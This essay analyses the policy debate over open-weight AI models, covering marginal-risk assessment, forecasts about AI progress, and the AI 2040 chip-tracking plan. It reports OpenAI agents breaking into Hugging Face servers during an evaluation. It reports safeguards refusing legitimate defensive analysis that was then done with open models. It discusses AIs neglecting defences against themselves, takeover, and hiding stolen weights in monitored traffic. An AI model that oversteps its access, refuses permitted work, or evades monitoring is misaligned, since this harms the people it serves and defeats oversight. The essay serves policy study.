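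The letter makes an economic case and a security case for open models. Universities and small companies can build on an open model without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task. They keep control of their data, and no supplier can withdraw or change the model they use. The risk of losing access to closed models became more concrete in June 2026, when the US government temporarily restricted models from OpenAI and Anthropic. On security, the letter argues that closed models can also fail or be breached, that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure, and that outsiders find more problems when they can examine a model. It admits that modified versions of open models "are difficult to trace or reverse".

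Many signatories would profit from this policy. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and others rent out servers or build products on models they didn't have to train. Security companies such as CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks also signed, and their customers would suffer if open models mainly helped attackers. But these companies sell more protection when attacks increase, which weakens their signatures as evidence that open models don't mainly help attackers.

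Hugging Face provides the best practical example for the letter's argument. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into its servers during a cybersecurity evaluation. Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with Claude Opus and Fable, but the models' safeguards misclassified the work as an attempted exploit and blocked it. The company used open-weight models instead, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A closed developer could avoid this problem by giving trusted defenders a version that refuses fewer requests. But defenders would need this access before an attack, and most small organisations won't have applied for it.

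The attack also supports the case against open release. It involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model, and Lawfare published a warning that open-weight models would soon be capable of similar hacking. OpenAI could stop its own agents, but there may be nobody able to stop agents running on an open-weight model.

### Marginal risk

Defenders of openness often ask about a release's marginal risk, meaning how much danger it adds to what people can already do. Kapoor, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) set out a way to assess this in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. An assessor names a specific threat, works out how serious it already is without open models and how good the existing defences are, and looks for evidence of what the open model adds. The assessor also considers how easily people could defend against the added risk and states any assumptions. When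 the team applied this method to published research on several kinds of misuse, it found that most studies had skipped some of these steps, often by not comparing the model with an ordinary web search.

This demand is fair, and it rules out many weak arguments against open release. If a model explains something that any library book explains, publishing it changes little. But it is hard to choose what to compare a release with. K3 looks like a modest improvement on GLM-5.2, with gains of 8 percentage points on ExploitBench and 6 steps on The Last Ones. Each release can pass such a comparison while the capabilities of open models keep growing, because every published model becomes part of the baseline for the next. An assessor could avoid this by comparing each release with what was available on a fixed date, or with a world in which no open model has the ability in question.

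Open release would add little to an attacker's capabilities if the attacker could get the same help from a paid service. Open models should therefore be compared with the help an attacker can get from closed models with their safeguards in place.

### Amodei's reply and the governments' positions

Anthropic did not sign the letter, and some observers accused it of wanting a ban on open weights to protect its business. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a post on 27 July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" (Axios, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, 2026). He added that protectionist bans would not address his most serious concerns about national security (Quartz, 2026).

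Amodei instead prefers keeping advanced chips from authoritarian governments, stopping large-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed (The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says the company has never called for banning open-weight* (2026)). Open models would have more trouble passing the same tests because their developers can't rely on monitoring and filters, as closed developers can. Mandatory testing could therefore prevent the release of the strongest open models without a ban, depending on where the government set the threshold.

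He also rejected the letter's claim that openness makes it easier to develop safeguards, and thought the opposite was at least as likely. Open-source software gets safer partly because someone who finds a flaw can fix it and users then install the fix. Outsiders can also find flaws in an open-weight model, and some safety research needs the weights, but people who want to misuse the model will keep the unfixed version.

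The US government has not settled on a position. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight models. A year later, after K3's release, some officials considered banning American companies from using Chinese ones, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic faces open weights ban accusations as 77 firms sign letter*. The administration also weighed sanctions on companies it accused of distillation. Mozilla writes that by September the government had debated a ban and decided against it. A ban would have protected American developers from cheap competition, and companies using the models from possible hidden flaws. It would have done little about misuse, since criminals and foreign governments could still have downloaded the models.

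China supports open release. On the day Moonshot published K3's weights, China's Commerce Ministry said that American threats of sanctions had no factual or legal basis and promised to take "all necessary measures" in response, according to *China's Moonshot AI open-sources key infrastructure technologies behind Kimi K3* in the state newspaper Global Times. Open release wins Chinese companies users abroad while American chip controls limit how much computing they can sell. If China took the lead in AI, it would have less to gain from giving its best models away.

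Britain focuses mostly on measuring the problem. AISI publishes its estimates of the lag so that defenders know how long they have to prepare, and it recommends combining several partial safeguards because none of them guarantees safety.

The European Union's AI Act is binding. It exempts open-source models from some paperwork, but not models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. At six operations per active parameter and token, a model with 104 billion active parameters exceeds that threshold after 16 trillion tokens. Alibaba trained its much smaller Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion, so K3.1 Pro is very likely above the threshold. Developers of such models have to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents, which is difficult when they can't see who is using the model. The European Commission can also order a developer to withdraw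 or recall a model. Moonshot could comply by closing its service in Europe and removing the model from Hugging Face, but existing copies would remain, as they did after the LLaMA leak.

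## The dispute over open models missing from AI 2027

If open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months, a scenario that spans several years has to cover what people will do with the open models. The best-known scenarios mostly left this out. In 2025, Andrew Dickson, who writes about the risks of open models, and Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027*'s lead author, argued about the omission.

### Dickson's objection

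Dickson (2025), in *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models…*, looked at three scenarios: *AI 2027*; *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*, by a writer who posts as joshc; and *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The term "open source" appears once in *AI 2027*, in an aside about activists, and never in joshc's scenario. Aschenbrenner discusses open models briefly but expects them to become irrelevant.

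Dickson's main argument uses the dates in *AI 2027*. In February 2028, in the ending where OpenBrain slows down, testers ask its model Safer-3 for the most dangerous thing it could do. It responds with plans for mirror life, organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things, which would probably destroy the biosphere. Dickson assumed that open models lag by about a year, so almost anyone could download a model with the same ability by February 2029. With the lag of four to seven months measured in 2026, the date would be between June and September 2028. The scenario runs to 2030, but no such open model appears in it.

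He makes the same point about loss of control. OpenBrain's staff worry in 2026 and 2027 that their models might act against them. A year later, people could run open models of equal ability without safeguards, and some would deliberately let them act freely. States such as North Korea, Iran and Russia may never train a frontier model, but they could combine an open one with the hackers and weapons they already have.

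Dickson thinks a slowdown could reduce the danger that a leading company loses control of its models, but may increase the danger from weapons that need less capability, because the world would wait longer for a superintelligent AI that could police them. How much that danger increases depends on who slows down. If only OpenBrain does, open developers can catch up with it. If everyone who trains large models slows down, open models won't improve much either, though people can still misuse the ones already published.

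Dickson doesn't oppose open models in general. He calls open-source software one of humanity's most important public goods and says he wants people to look for alternatives to regulation while there is time.

### Aschenbrenner's prediction

Aschenbrenner at least gave a reason for setting open models aside. He wrote in 2024 that the leading companies were making nearly all the progress in frontier algorithms and had stopped publishing their advances. He expected "far more divergence" between closed and open models within a couple of years.

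So far the lag has shrunk instead. Dickson cited an Epoch estimate of about one year, and Epoch's figure for May 2026 was about four months. Aschenbrenner was right that the leading American companies had become secretive, but other developers still copied their methods for training reasoning models within months. Chinese companies also published methods of their own.

His prediction could still come true in another sense, because open models could become much weaker than closed ones without falling any further behind in time. If the leaders' ability doubles every *D* months and open models are *L* months behind, the leaders are ahead by a factor of 2 to the power of *L*/*D*. Mozilla's figures, which include a lag of 4.4 months, give a factor of 1.74. If AI research sped up until ability doubled every month, the same lag would mean a factor of 21.

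### Kokotajlo's replies

Kokotajlo first replied, in the comments below Dickson's post, that a year is already a long time in AI, and that during an intelligence explosion, when AI systems rapidly improve their successors, being a year behind "means irrelevance". He allowed that some minor developer might publish a model in 2028 that matched the best one from February 2027, but he argued that by then an "army of superintelligences" would be at work in the economy and the military. With access to American intelligence data, it would probably discover any terrorists who were building a bioweapon. If someone made mirror life anyway, the superintelligences would know how to stop it, or at least how to keep people safe while it wrecked the biosphere.

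He expects open models before 2028 to be too weak to make a supervirus on their own. They might help people somewhat, but he argues that few groups want to make one. He said he would be much more worried by evidence of, say, ten groups that would love to build such a virus and lack only the knowledge that a language model could give them.

If even ten groups each had a 1% chance of succeeding in any year, the world would face a risk of almost 10% a year. Surveillance that stopped 95% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed would cut this to 0.5% a year, which still adds up to 39% over a century. Kokotajlo's answer might therefore be good enough for the few years his scenario covers but not for a settlement that has to last.

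The two men also make different assumptions about how far open models lag behind. If OpenBrain works at ten times the normal pace for a year, an open developer working at the normal pace would need ten years to make the same progress. Dickson's date of February 2029 requires open developers to speed up as much as OpenBrain, or to get the ability by distillation or theft. They could use their own models for research, but they would have far fewer chips. Very fast progress therefore strengthens Kokotajlo's argument in two ways, since the dangerous open model arrives later than Dickson expects and meets a stronger defender.

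Dickson asked for surveys or papers supporting the claim that open models would be irrelevant. Kokotajlo pointed to the research behind *AI 2027* and said he wouldn't trust a survey, because hardly anyone had thought seriously about the subject. Most of his case therefore depends on his own group's forecast. He said more than once that he was not confident, and invited Dickson to write a counter-scenario.

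### Relative and absolute capability

Kokotajlo is mostly concerned with who would win a conflict, which depends on relative capability, or how strong an actor is compared with its rivals. Dickson is mostly concerned with how much damage anyone could do, which depends on absolute capability, or what an actor can do regardless of how strong its rivals are. A group with an open model might lose every contest with OpenBrain but still kill a great many people before it was defeated.

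Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how small actors can gain absolute capability without gaining on the leaders. They write the performance *p* that a developer gets from spending *i* dollars on computing as

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Here *f*ₕ turns dollars into computing operations, and *f*ₐ turns operations into performance. Better chips improve *f*ₕ and better algorithms improve *f*ₐ. These improvements have two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance each year, so the developers with the largest budgets stay ahead and usually discover new capabilities first.

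The cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, halving about every six months. This roughly matches the trends that Pilz and colleagues report, in which computing power per dollar doubled every two years and better algorithms halved the computing needed every nine months. If those trends continued, a training run that costs $100 million today would cost $10,000 in about seven years.

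Small actors have to wait those seven years only if they must train the model themselves. When a developer publishes the weights, small actors get the capability at once, so they wait only as long as the open-weight lag.

How well the leaders can use their advantage to protect everyone else depends on the field. In cybersecurity, a stronger model can find flaws before attackers with weaker models do, so the software's owners can repair them. Pilz and colleagues warn that in biology, even a very good model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a somewhat weaker one. The advantage also shrinks when a task has a ceiling beyond which better performance adds little, because the others catch up once the leaders reach it. The leaders can still run many more copies of their models, which helps in scanning the world's software but perhaps much less in treating an infection nobody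 has a drug for.

### The vulnerable world argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described a general version of Dickson's worry in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventing things to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. For example, Bostrom imagines that physicists had found an easy way to make nuclear weapons from common materials. A few people in any large population want mass destruction, and no state can watch everyone, so sooner or later somebody would use such a weapon.

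Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological progress will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world becomes much better at preventive policing and global governance. He describes an extreme form of such policing, a "high-tech panopticon" that monitors everybody all the time. He is well aware of how a government could abuse it.

In a second post, *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models*, Dickson (2026) argued that Kokotajlo's reply similarly depends on the United States monitoring most users of open models around the world by about 2028 and being ready to intervene by force. *AI 2027* includes no such system, although it covers later years. Dickson doubts that one country could set it up alone, and notes that proposals for US–Chinese cooperation are still at the stage of reviving talks. Few AI leaders defend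 the idea in public. Dario Amodei has written that some large-scale surveillance with powerful AI should perhaps count as a crime against humanity.

Surveillance could be narrower if an attack needs something rare. Governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and control some laboratory equipment, as Pilz and colleagues suggest, without reading anyone's conversations with a model. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* similarly argues that preventing the spread of nuclear weapons was partly enforceable only because they need enriched uranium, and even then it has taken inspectors, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. A cyberattack needs nothing comparably rare, since a computer and an internet connection are enough.

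Which premise matters most depends on how fast AI improves and whether better AI can stop attacks made with weaker AI.

| | Better AI can stop the attack | Better AI cannot stop the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Very fast progress | Open models matter little, as Kokotajlo expects | Someone has to find attackers before they act |
| Slower progress | Defenders have to finish their work within the lag | Someone has to find attackers, with less capable AI to help, or keep the ability from becoming public |

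Kokotajlo's case is strongest in the top left cell. For bioweapons, he partly relies on the top right cell, where the superintelligences have to act as police. Late 2026 is closer to the bottom row, because Kimi K3 can already attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own and there is no army of superintelligences.

### What novices can do with a model

Dickson's own argument also assumes that people who hold a capable model can do harm with it. The Arms Control Association's *Unleashing AI for Peace* makes a strong version of this claim, calling a cheap model on local hardware "the perfect assistant" for a non-state actor that wants a weapon of mass destruction. The best direct test so far gave a much less dramatic result.

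For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They worked alone in a laboratory in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The team randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading language models, with the safety classifiers switched off, and 76 to use only the internet. Five tasks modelled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus common in gene therapy. Three of the tasks formed the core sequence, which was growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

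Four people with language models (5.2%) completed the core sequence, as did five without them (6.6%). The models seemed to help with parts of the work. In cell culture, 69% of those with models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without, and they finished about six days sooner. They also got further at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. But the models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and reagents, and participants in both groups rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

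With only nine successes, the trial could not rule out a large effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the groups' success rates is 0.24 to 2.62. The team had planned for success rates of 19% and 40%, but the tasks turned out to be far harder. At the observed rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, the team estimated that models make success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

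The experiment was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. The team supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and did not ask anyone to combine the steps into one project. But the participants could not study at home, ask anyone for help or continue after eight weeks, whereas a terrorist group could take years or recruit a biologist.

The models are also old. The trial began with Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 arrived partway through. This seriously limits what the trial shows about the best closed models today, but it matters less for Dickson's dispute with Kokotajlo. If open models follow closed ones in biology with the usual lag, which nobody has established, the open models of about the end of 2025 were similar to those in the trial. In that case, the result supports Kokotajlo's view that open models give novices only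 modest help in the early years, but it is weak evidence about 2028.

Anthropic's assessment of a newer model is more worrying. Its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) says that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", though the company judged that the model had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. This is a company's judgement rather than a randomised trial, and it concerns well-resourced actors rather than novices. A minor state or a rich terrorist organisation may already have the laboratory skills that the novices lacked, and would therefore benefit more from a model's knowledge. With a lag of four to seven months from June 2026, an open equivalent would appear between October 2026 and January 2027, though the weak science scores of Kimi K3.1 Pro suggest that it will take longer.

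### Whether a small disaster would come first

Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, discussed open models in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a summer 2026 post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He is not very worried that open models will take over the world, because closed models are about six months ahead, which would give their developers time to prepare. He is more worried about misuse, but he doesn't think fighting for a ban now is worth the political downsides. He expects governments to ban open weights after the first small disaster.

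Alexander points out that most bioterrorists are incompetent. The median death toll of the non-state attacks on Wikipedia's list is zero. AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so he expects an early attack that kills a few people and frightens governments into acting.

Alexander acknowledges the main weakness of this argument, which is that attacks are so rare and AI improves so quickly that nobody may attempt one while AI's help grows from 2 times to 1,000 times. That growth takes nine doublings, or three years if AI's help doubles every four months and nine months if it doubles every month. If someone attempts an attack every two years on average, the chance of at least one attempt, and so of any warning, is 78% over three years and 31% over nine months. Alexander expects attacks to become more frequent as AI makes them easier,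 which would raise both numbers.

Alexander's reassurance works best if progress is fairly slow, while Kokotajlo's depends on very fast progress. A ban would also leave people with the models they had already downloaded, so the warning has to come while those models are still relatively harmless.

### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, takes a position between Dickson's alarm and Kokotajlo's confidence in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She agrees that AI could soon help bad actors carry out catastrophic attacks, but she does not think anyone can indefinitely prevent the necessary capability from spreading.

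Her reason is close to the access effect. A government can track the frontier by watching the few developers with the largest clusters, but to stop people from engineering smallpox in a garage, it has to restrict a fixed level of capability, which keeps getting cheaper to reach. She compares this to a world where a nuclear weapon needs less uranium every year, until inspectors have to watch anyone who owns a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

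Toner would therefore use the adaptation buffer, the time before a frontier capability spreads, to prepare. Governments could help hospitals and power companies improve their security, screen DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment and build the capacity to make vaccines quickly. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had proposed the same general approach of reducing the harm from a given amount of diffusion. They argue that controlling who develops AI becomes harder as the number of developers grows and blocks useful applications along with harmful ones.

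Toner suggests that developers could lengthen the buffer by holding back open releases for a while, and that researchers could do so by learning to predict dangerous capabilities before they arrive. Prediction may now matter more, because if open models follow in six months and a defence takes two years to build, work on the defence has to begin eighteen months before the capability first appears. Toner thought the world had already reached this stage for models that help novices make known pathogens.

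The obvious objection is that people may waste the time they get. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that superintelligence could kill everyone, asked why nobody had built an AI to talk people out of AI-induced psychosis before the problem appeared. He added that governments did not stop risky virus research even after Covid-19, let alone invest massively in defences. Toner's plan depends on many institutions acting before they suffer any damage, and Alexander expects that they won't.

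The buffer might also disappear without warning. Toner notes that someone could invent a technique that makes already downloaded models much better at hacking. If progress is very fast, several new threats may arrive at once, along with economic and political upheaval, and she writes that she doesn't much like our chances in that case. She also acknowledges that her proposal offers little protection against AI systems that act against people on their own. The proposal is therefore weakest in the fast scenario that Kokotajlo describes, and strongest in a slower world where defences work once they are built.

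### Buterin's case for widely held defences

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wrote a critique of *AI 2027* in July 2025, concerned mainly with an AI takeover rather than with terrorists. He thinks relying on a single good AI to win the race is very risky, because a hostile AI could take over the central defence system and use it to attack. He wants individuals to have AI that runs on their own machines and is loyal to them. He also wants to "armor the sheep" instead of hunting down every wolf, for example by using sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings to stop infections. For these reasons, he thinks hostility to open source is becoming more dangerous.

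Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed with Buterin about open source and the danger of relying on a single hegemon. He disagreed with Buterin's preference for protecting potential victims over stopping attackers. Society deals with murder by catching murderers, he wrote, because it can't give everyone body armour that works. He would choose between the two approaches case by case, and thinks that with superintelligence the important thing is for the most powerful AI to be trustworthy.

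Kokotajlo also doubts that the defences would exist in time. In the ending of *AI 2027* where nobody slows down, humanity never learns to make AI loyal to anyone. The leading AI systems are the best at building defences, but they would quietly neglect any that could stop them. A rival with a trustworthy AI might be six months behind, and Kokotajlo fears that is too long. Tom Davidson, another researcher, replied that six months is not much when both attack and defence need physical equipment that takes years to install.

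Kokotajlo thinks open models will be too weak either to threaten the leaders or to protect anyone from them, which is at least consistent. But defence, like attack, sometimes depends only on absolute capability. A good air filter removes a virus no matter how capable the AI that designed the virus was. Where such defences exist, an open model a year behind the leaders may be good enough to design them and help install them. It would be much less useful against an opponent that keeps inventing new attacks.

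### Scenarios where concentration can vary

*The future of AI*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, avoids the fixed assumption that Dickson criticises. Its five scenarios, each with two endings, differ mainly in whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one actor dominates development or several compete.

In a scenario called Plateau, large models stop improving as quickly as expected, and open ones spread widely. In one ending, prices stay low, large companies and essential services defend themselves against rising cybercrime, and nobody gets a new bioweapon, partly because biological models remain too weak. In the other ending, a company called FrontierAI makes a breakthrough in 2027, and a few months later OmniAI publishes the weights of a comparable model, with safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning. Researchers break the safeguards in December, and hackers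 then cripple retailers, logistics networks and local governments. Open models spread to a similar extent in both endings, which differ largely because of what the models can do.

In the Big AI scenario, the United States bars the open release of models above a certain size after a series of deepfakes. In one ending, Europe trains competitive open models anyway, and people who dislike the American services can switch to them. In the other, a few American companies gain so much power that they can threaten to withdraw from Europe and cause an economic crisis.

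Neither scenario includes an intelligence explosion, so they don't refute Kokotajlo, but they do cover a world with slower AI progress, where his answer to Dickson is weakest. They also include a drawback of restricting open models that is missing from a story about terrorists: customers and whole countries lose an alternative to the leading companies.

In both scenarios, the threshold for a ban on open release is 10²⁶ training operations. Kimi K3.1 Pro would need about 160 trillion training tokens to reach it. That is ten times as many as it would need to reach the European Union's threshold, and almost nine times as many as Alibaba used for Qwen2.5. Reinforcement learning adds to the number of operations, but a law with a 10²⁶ threshold might well have allowed the strongest open model of 2026.

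## AI 2040, a settlement that tracks chips

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, a recommendation written as a year-by-year story and subtitled *Plan A*. The story's world is on course to reach superintelligence (AI far better than the best people at almost everything) in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments make a deal that delays it to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, called the scenario a proposal and not a prediction in a podcast interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarised.

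### From chip factories to audited data centres

Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario but is not a listed author, explains the deal in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). By the late 2020s the US government thinks AI is getting out of hand but fears that China would take the lead if America slowed down alone. It therefore proposes joint regulation. China has similar worries and is losing the race, so an enforced tie would suit it. The two governments don't trust each other, so each needs the deal to be worth keeping even if the other cheats as much as it can.

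The governments start with new chips, which are the easiest to track. Only a few companies, such as Nvidia and Huawei, design AI chips, and only a few can make them, such as TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. The governments order these companies to supply only licensed customers and send inspectors to check.

The next step is to find the chips already sold. Most are in data centres that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, so they are hard to hide. Inspectors trace the rest through the chip companies' customer records. According to Alexander, AI 2040 estimates that this search would find 98.5% of existing chips.

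Both countries then move their chips to licensed data centres, where the other side's auditors check that monitoring equipment is in place and has not been tampered with. The equipment would take one to two years to get ready. Once each government can see what the other's chips are doing, they agree on a ceiling for how capable AI may become and raise it together. Private companies keep training models below the ceiling, and people everywhere can use them. The governments stop raising the ceiling in the mid-2030s, at about the level of the most brilliant humans, and AI systems of that level work on how to make a superintelligence safe.

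AI 2040 also calls for each side to be able to destroy the other's chips if the deal collapses, which requires knowing where those chips are. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's launch post, readers discuss putting American data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of Chinese weapons.

### Keeping new weights inside

The plan needs security that can withstand attacks by the strongest states, which is SL5 on RAND's scale. It separates the data centres that serve customers from those that train new models. The customer data centres run only approved models and may send out only the models' verified output. The training data centres may send out about 1 megabyte per second in total, and a public database keeps a copy of everything they send.

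Alexander writes that getting the weights out over the network would take decades at the permitted bandwidth. For today's models, that is true if a thief can use only a small fraction of the connection. At the full 1 megabyte per second, the 8-bit version of Mistral Large 4 would take 12 days and Kimi K3 would take 18. But anyone can inspect the traffic, so the thief would have to hide the weights in ordinary-looking code and reports. If hidden data could make up 0.1% of the traffic, the same transfers would take 33 and 49 years. One reader of the launch post asked for a measured limit on how much data a thief could hide, and said that nobody was working on one.

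*AI 2040* says a leak of weights would speed up secret projects and increase misuse, though neither would necessarily be fatal. In the scenario, large-scale development stops for about six months in 2029 and resumes in January 2030, once the governments are confident in their precautions. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a list of open questions that came out a day after the scenario, asks whether anyone could tell early that theft is preventable. If the governments were not confident, they could stay paused, but the plan relies on them agreeing eventually.

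The list also includes finding better ways to limit what imitators gain from distillation. Customers worldwide can use the best models under this plan, so a shortage of chips would be almost the only limit on imitators.

### The chips that inspectors miss

The figures for how much hardware might stay hidden seem inconsistent. Alexander's figure is 1.5% of existing chips. In the launch discussion, one author assumes a covert project with as much computing power as about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That would be 0.25% of the world's total, which the author puts at the equivalent of about 200 million H100s at the start of 2029.

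The third figure comes from the plan's supplement on covert projects, which a reader quotes below the list of open questions. The supplement estimates, with 80% confidence, that a competent Chinese effort that starts diverting chips a year before the deal could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The median estimate is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that someone discovers the project later.

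These figures are easiest to reconcile if Alexander's 1.5% is a cautious upper estimate, since it is just above the top of the 80% range. The 500,000 chips would then be a smaller project, inside the range, that AI 2040 uses for one branch of its story. Alternatively, the 1.5% may apply to each country separately, because Alexander writes at one point that America can be sure of at least 98.5% of China's chips. If China had 33 million of the world's 200 million chips, 1.5% of its chips would be about 500,000.

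Chip smuggling suggests how hard the search would be. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power. More chips may therefore have escaped American export controls by 2025 than the covert project in the story has in total. Inspectors would also depend on customer records, and smuggled chips are the most likely to have false ones.

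However, 660,000 chips are only 0.33% of 200 million, so the inspectors could miss all of them and still meet the 98.5% target. The inspectors could also enter buildings, while Epoch had to rely on indictments, press reports and estimates. The comparison suggests that the percentages in AI 2040 are plausible, but it gives little reason to trust the lower end of the range.

### Why a hidden project would be slow

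AI 2040 expects a covert project using the hidden chips to need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. One reader of the launch post found this baffling because superintelligence arrives about a year after the date of the deal in the branch where nobody slows down, so the covert project seems to take over ten years to do one year's work. An author replied that computing power is a key driver of progress and the project has very little of it.

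The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times less computing power for research makes an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8 times. If the same relationship holds at every scale, a project with *r* times less computing power is slower by a factor of

*r*^0.78

because 10 to the power of 0.78 is 6. The author who gave the world total said that about half of it goes to AI research, which makes 100 million H100-equivalents. Suppose a leading developer has a fifth of that, or 20 million. A project with 500,000 has 40 times less and takes about 18 years to do one year of the developer's work. The table repeats the calculation for the other estimates and shows how many copies of a trillion-parameter model the chips could run at eight chips per copy.

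| Hidden H100-equivalents | Share of 200 million | Copies of the model | Years per year of a leading developer's work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 0.1% | 25,000 | 36 (12–64) |
| 500,000 | 0.25% | 62,500 | 18 (7–28) |
| 1.5 million | 0.75% | 187,500 | 7.5 (4–10) |
| 3 million | 1.5% | 375,000 | 4.4 (3–5.5) |

On this rough calculation, the decade is safe if the hidden project has 500,000 chips but not if it has 1.5% of the world's chips. The result also depends on what the hidden project is compared with. If the open world's 100 million research chips all worked as one project, even a hidden project with three million chips would need about 15 years to match one year of the open project's progress.

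The formula leaves out two factors that have opposite effects on the project. One reader thinks most chips fail after about five years, which would hurt a project that can't buy replacements. But the project can use whatever researchers elsewhere publish, and under this plan they publish nearly all their work.

The governments also have years to find the project. AI 2040 states with high confidence that no such project exists by 2040 in its story, partly because AI systems can audit a data centre without revealing its secrets, and partly because there are reliable lie detectors. One author put the chance of such lie detectors in this kind of world at about two in three. Without these inventions, he thought someone would very likely still detect a project of this size, but he was less sure.

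### Racing and misuse

The covert project's hidden chips can run 62,500 copies of a model, while the world's 200 million chips could run 25 million. Outnumbered 400 to one, the project is very poorly placed to reach superintelligence first. The same number of hidden chips can still be far more than a criminal needs.

An attack with an existing model would not need as many as 62,500 copies. Kimi K3 needs 24 chips per copy, so 500,000 chips would run only about 20,800 copies, but these could attack about 950 networks like AISI's simulated one at the same time. Each network would face 22 attempts, enough for a 90% chance of breaching it. A government that had gone to great trouble to hide the chips would probably not risk exposing them this way, but small actors could do serious harm with far fewer chips.

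Suppose the inspectors did much better than anyone expects and found 99.999% of the world's 200 million H100-equivalents. The remaining 2,000 could run 83 copies of K3, at 24 per copy. Some holders of model weights don't need AI chips at all, since Mistral Large 4 ran on an Apple desktop. Counting chips works against a project that needs hundreds of thousands of them, but it can't be accurate enough to stop someone from running a single copy of K3.

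The plan would still make misuse harder, mainly by stopping people from renting chips to run unapproved models. Today someone who has downloaded K3 can rent the chips to run it. Under the deal, nearly all chips would be in data centres that run only approved models for customers. The research data centres would also sell computing time to the public, but anyone who asked could see their records. People with an unapproved model would have to run it on their own hardware, and factories would no longer sell them new AI chips. This should limit attacks that need many copies of a model running at once, such as a campaign against thousands of companies.

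None of these steps recovers weights that someone downloaded, stole or published before the deal. The security measures in AI 2040 protect the models in the licensed data centres, which will be better than any in circulation.

The danger from older copies depends on when the deal starts. In AI 2040, development stops in 2029. If open-weight models still trail closed ones by four to seven months, the public will by then have models about as good as the best closed ones of late 2028 or early 2029. In the scenario, those are within about two years of superintelligence, so they would be much more dangerous than K3. AI 2040 calls for the deal as early as possible because covert projects are more worrying once AI has begun to automate AI research. An early deal would also leave weaker models in public hands, which may be an equally good reason.

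AI 2040 does include heavy spending on defence. The AI Futures Project lists among its unfinished work a $100 trillion plan for the mid-2030s to defend against biological attacks, cyberattacks, AI persuasion and other threats. That might be enough to protect people from almost anything an open model of 2029 could help with. But the budget depends on the scenario's enormous economic growth, and it would arrive about five years after the models.

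### Publishing all the research

The most unusual part of the plan is what AI 2040 calls total research transparency. Companies publish nearly all their AI research, including code, experiments and training runs. The weights, much of the training data and a few other sensitive details stay inside the data centres. Anyone can buy computing time there and run experiments on the newest models.

AI 2040 gives several reasons for making the evidence public. Officials who have to decide whether a model is safe would otherwise depend on experts from the companies they regulate. Public evidence also lets academics and competitors find mistakes. Cheating is harder too, because a government that wants to hide a forbidden training run can't predict how thousands of outsiders will analyse its records.

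Publication should also make companies less eager to race. Many researchers think readable reasoning traces are useful for safety. But each company has a motive to explore models whose reasoning nobody can read, in case a competitor does so first. If all research is public, a company can see that nobody else is trying, and would have to share any advantage it gained by going first.

The drawback is that covert projects can read the research too. AI 2040 compares three arrangements and estimates how much algorithmic progress would leak under each.

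| Arrangement | Share of algorithmic progress that leaks |
|---|---|
| Companies publish nearly everything | About 67% |
| Researchers work behind a security barrier but can leave, and auditors publish edited reports | About 47% |
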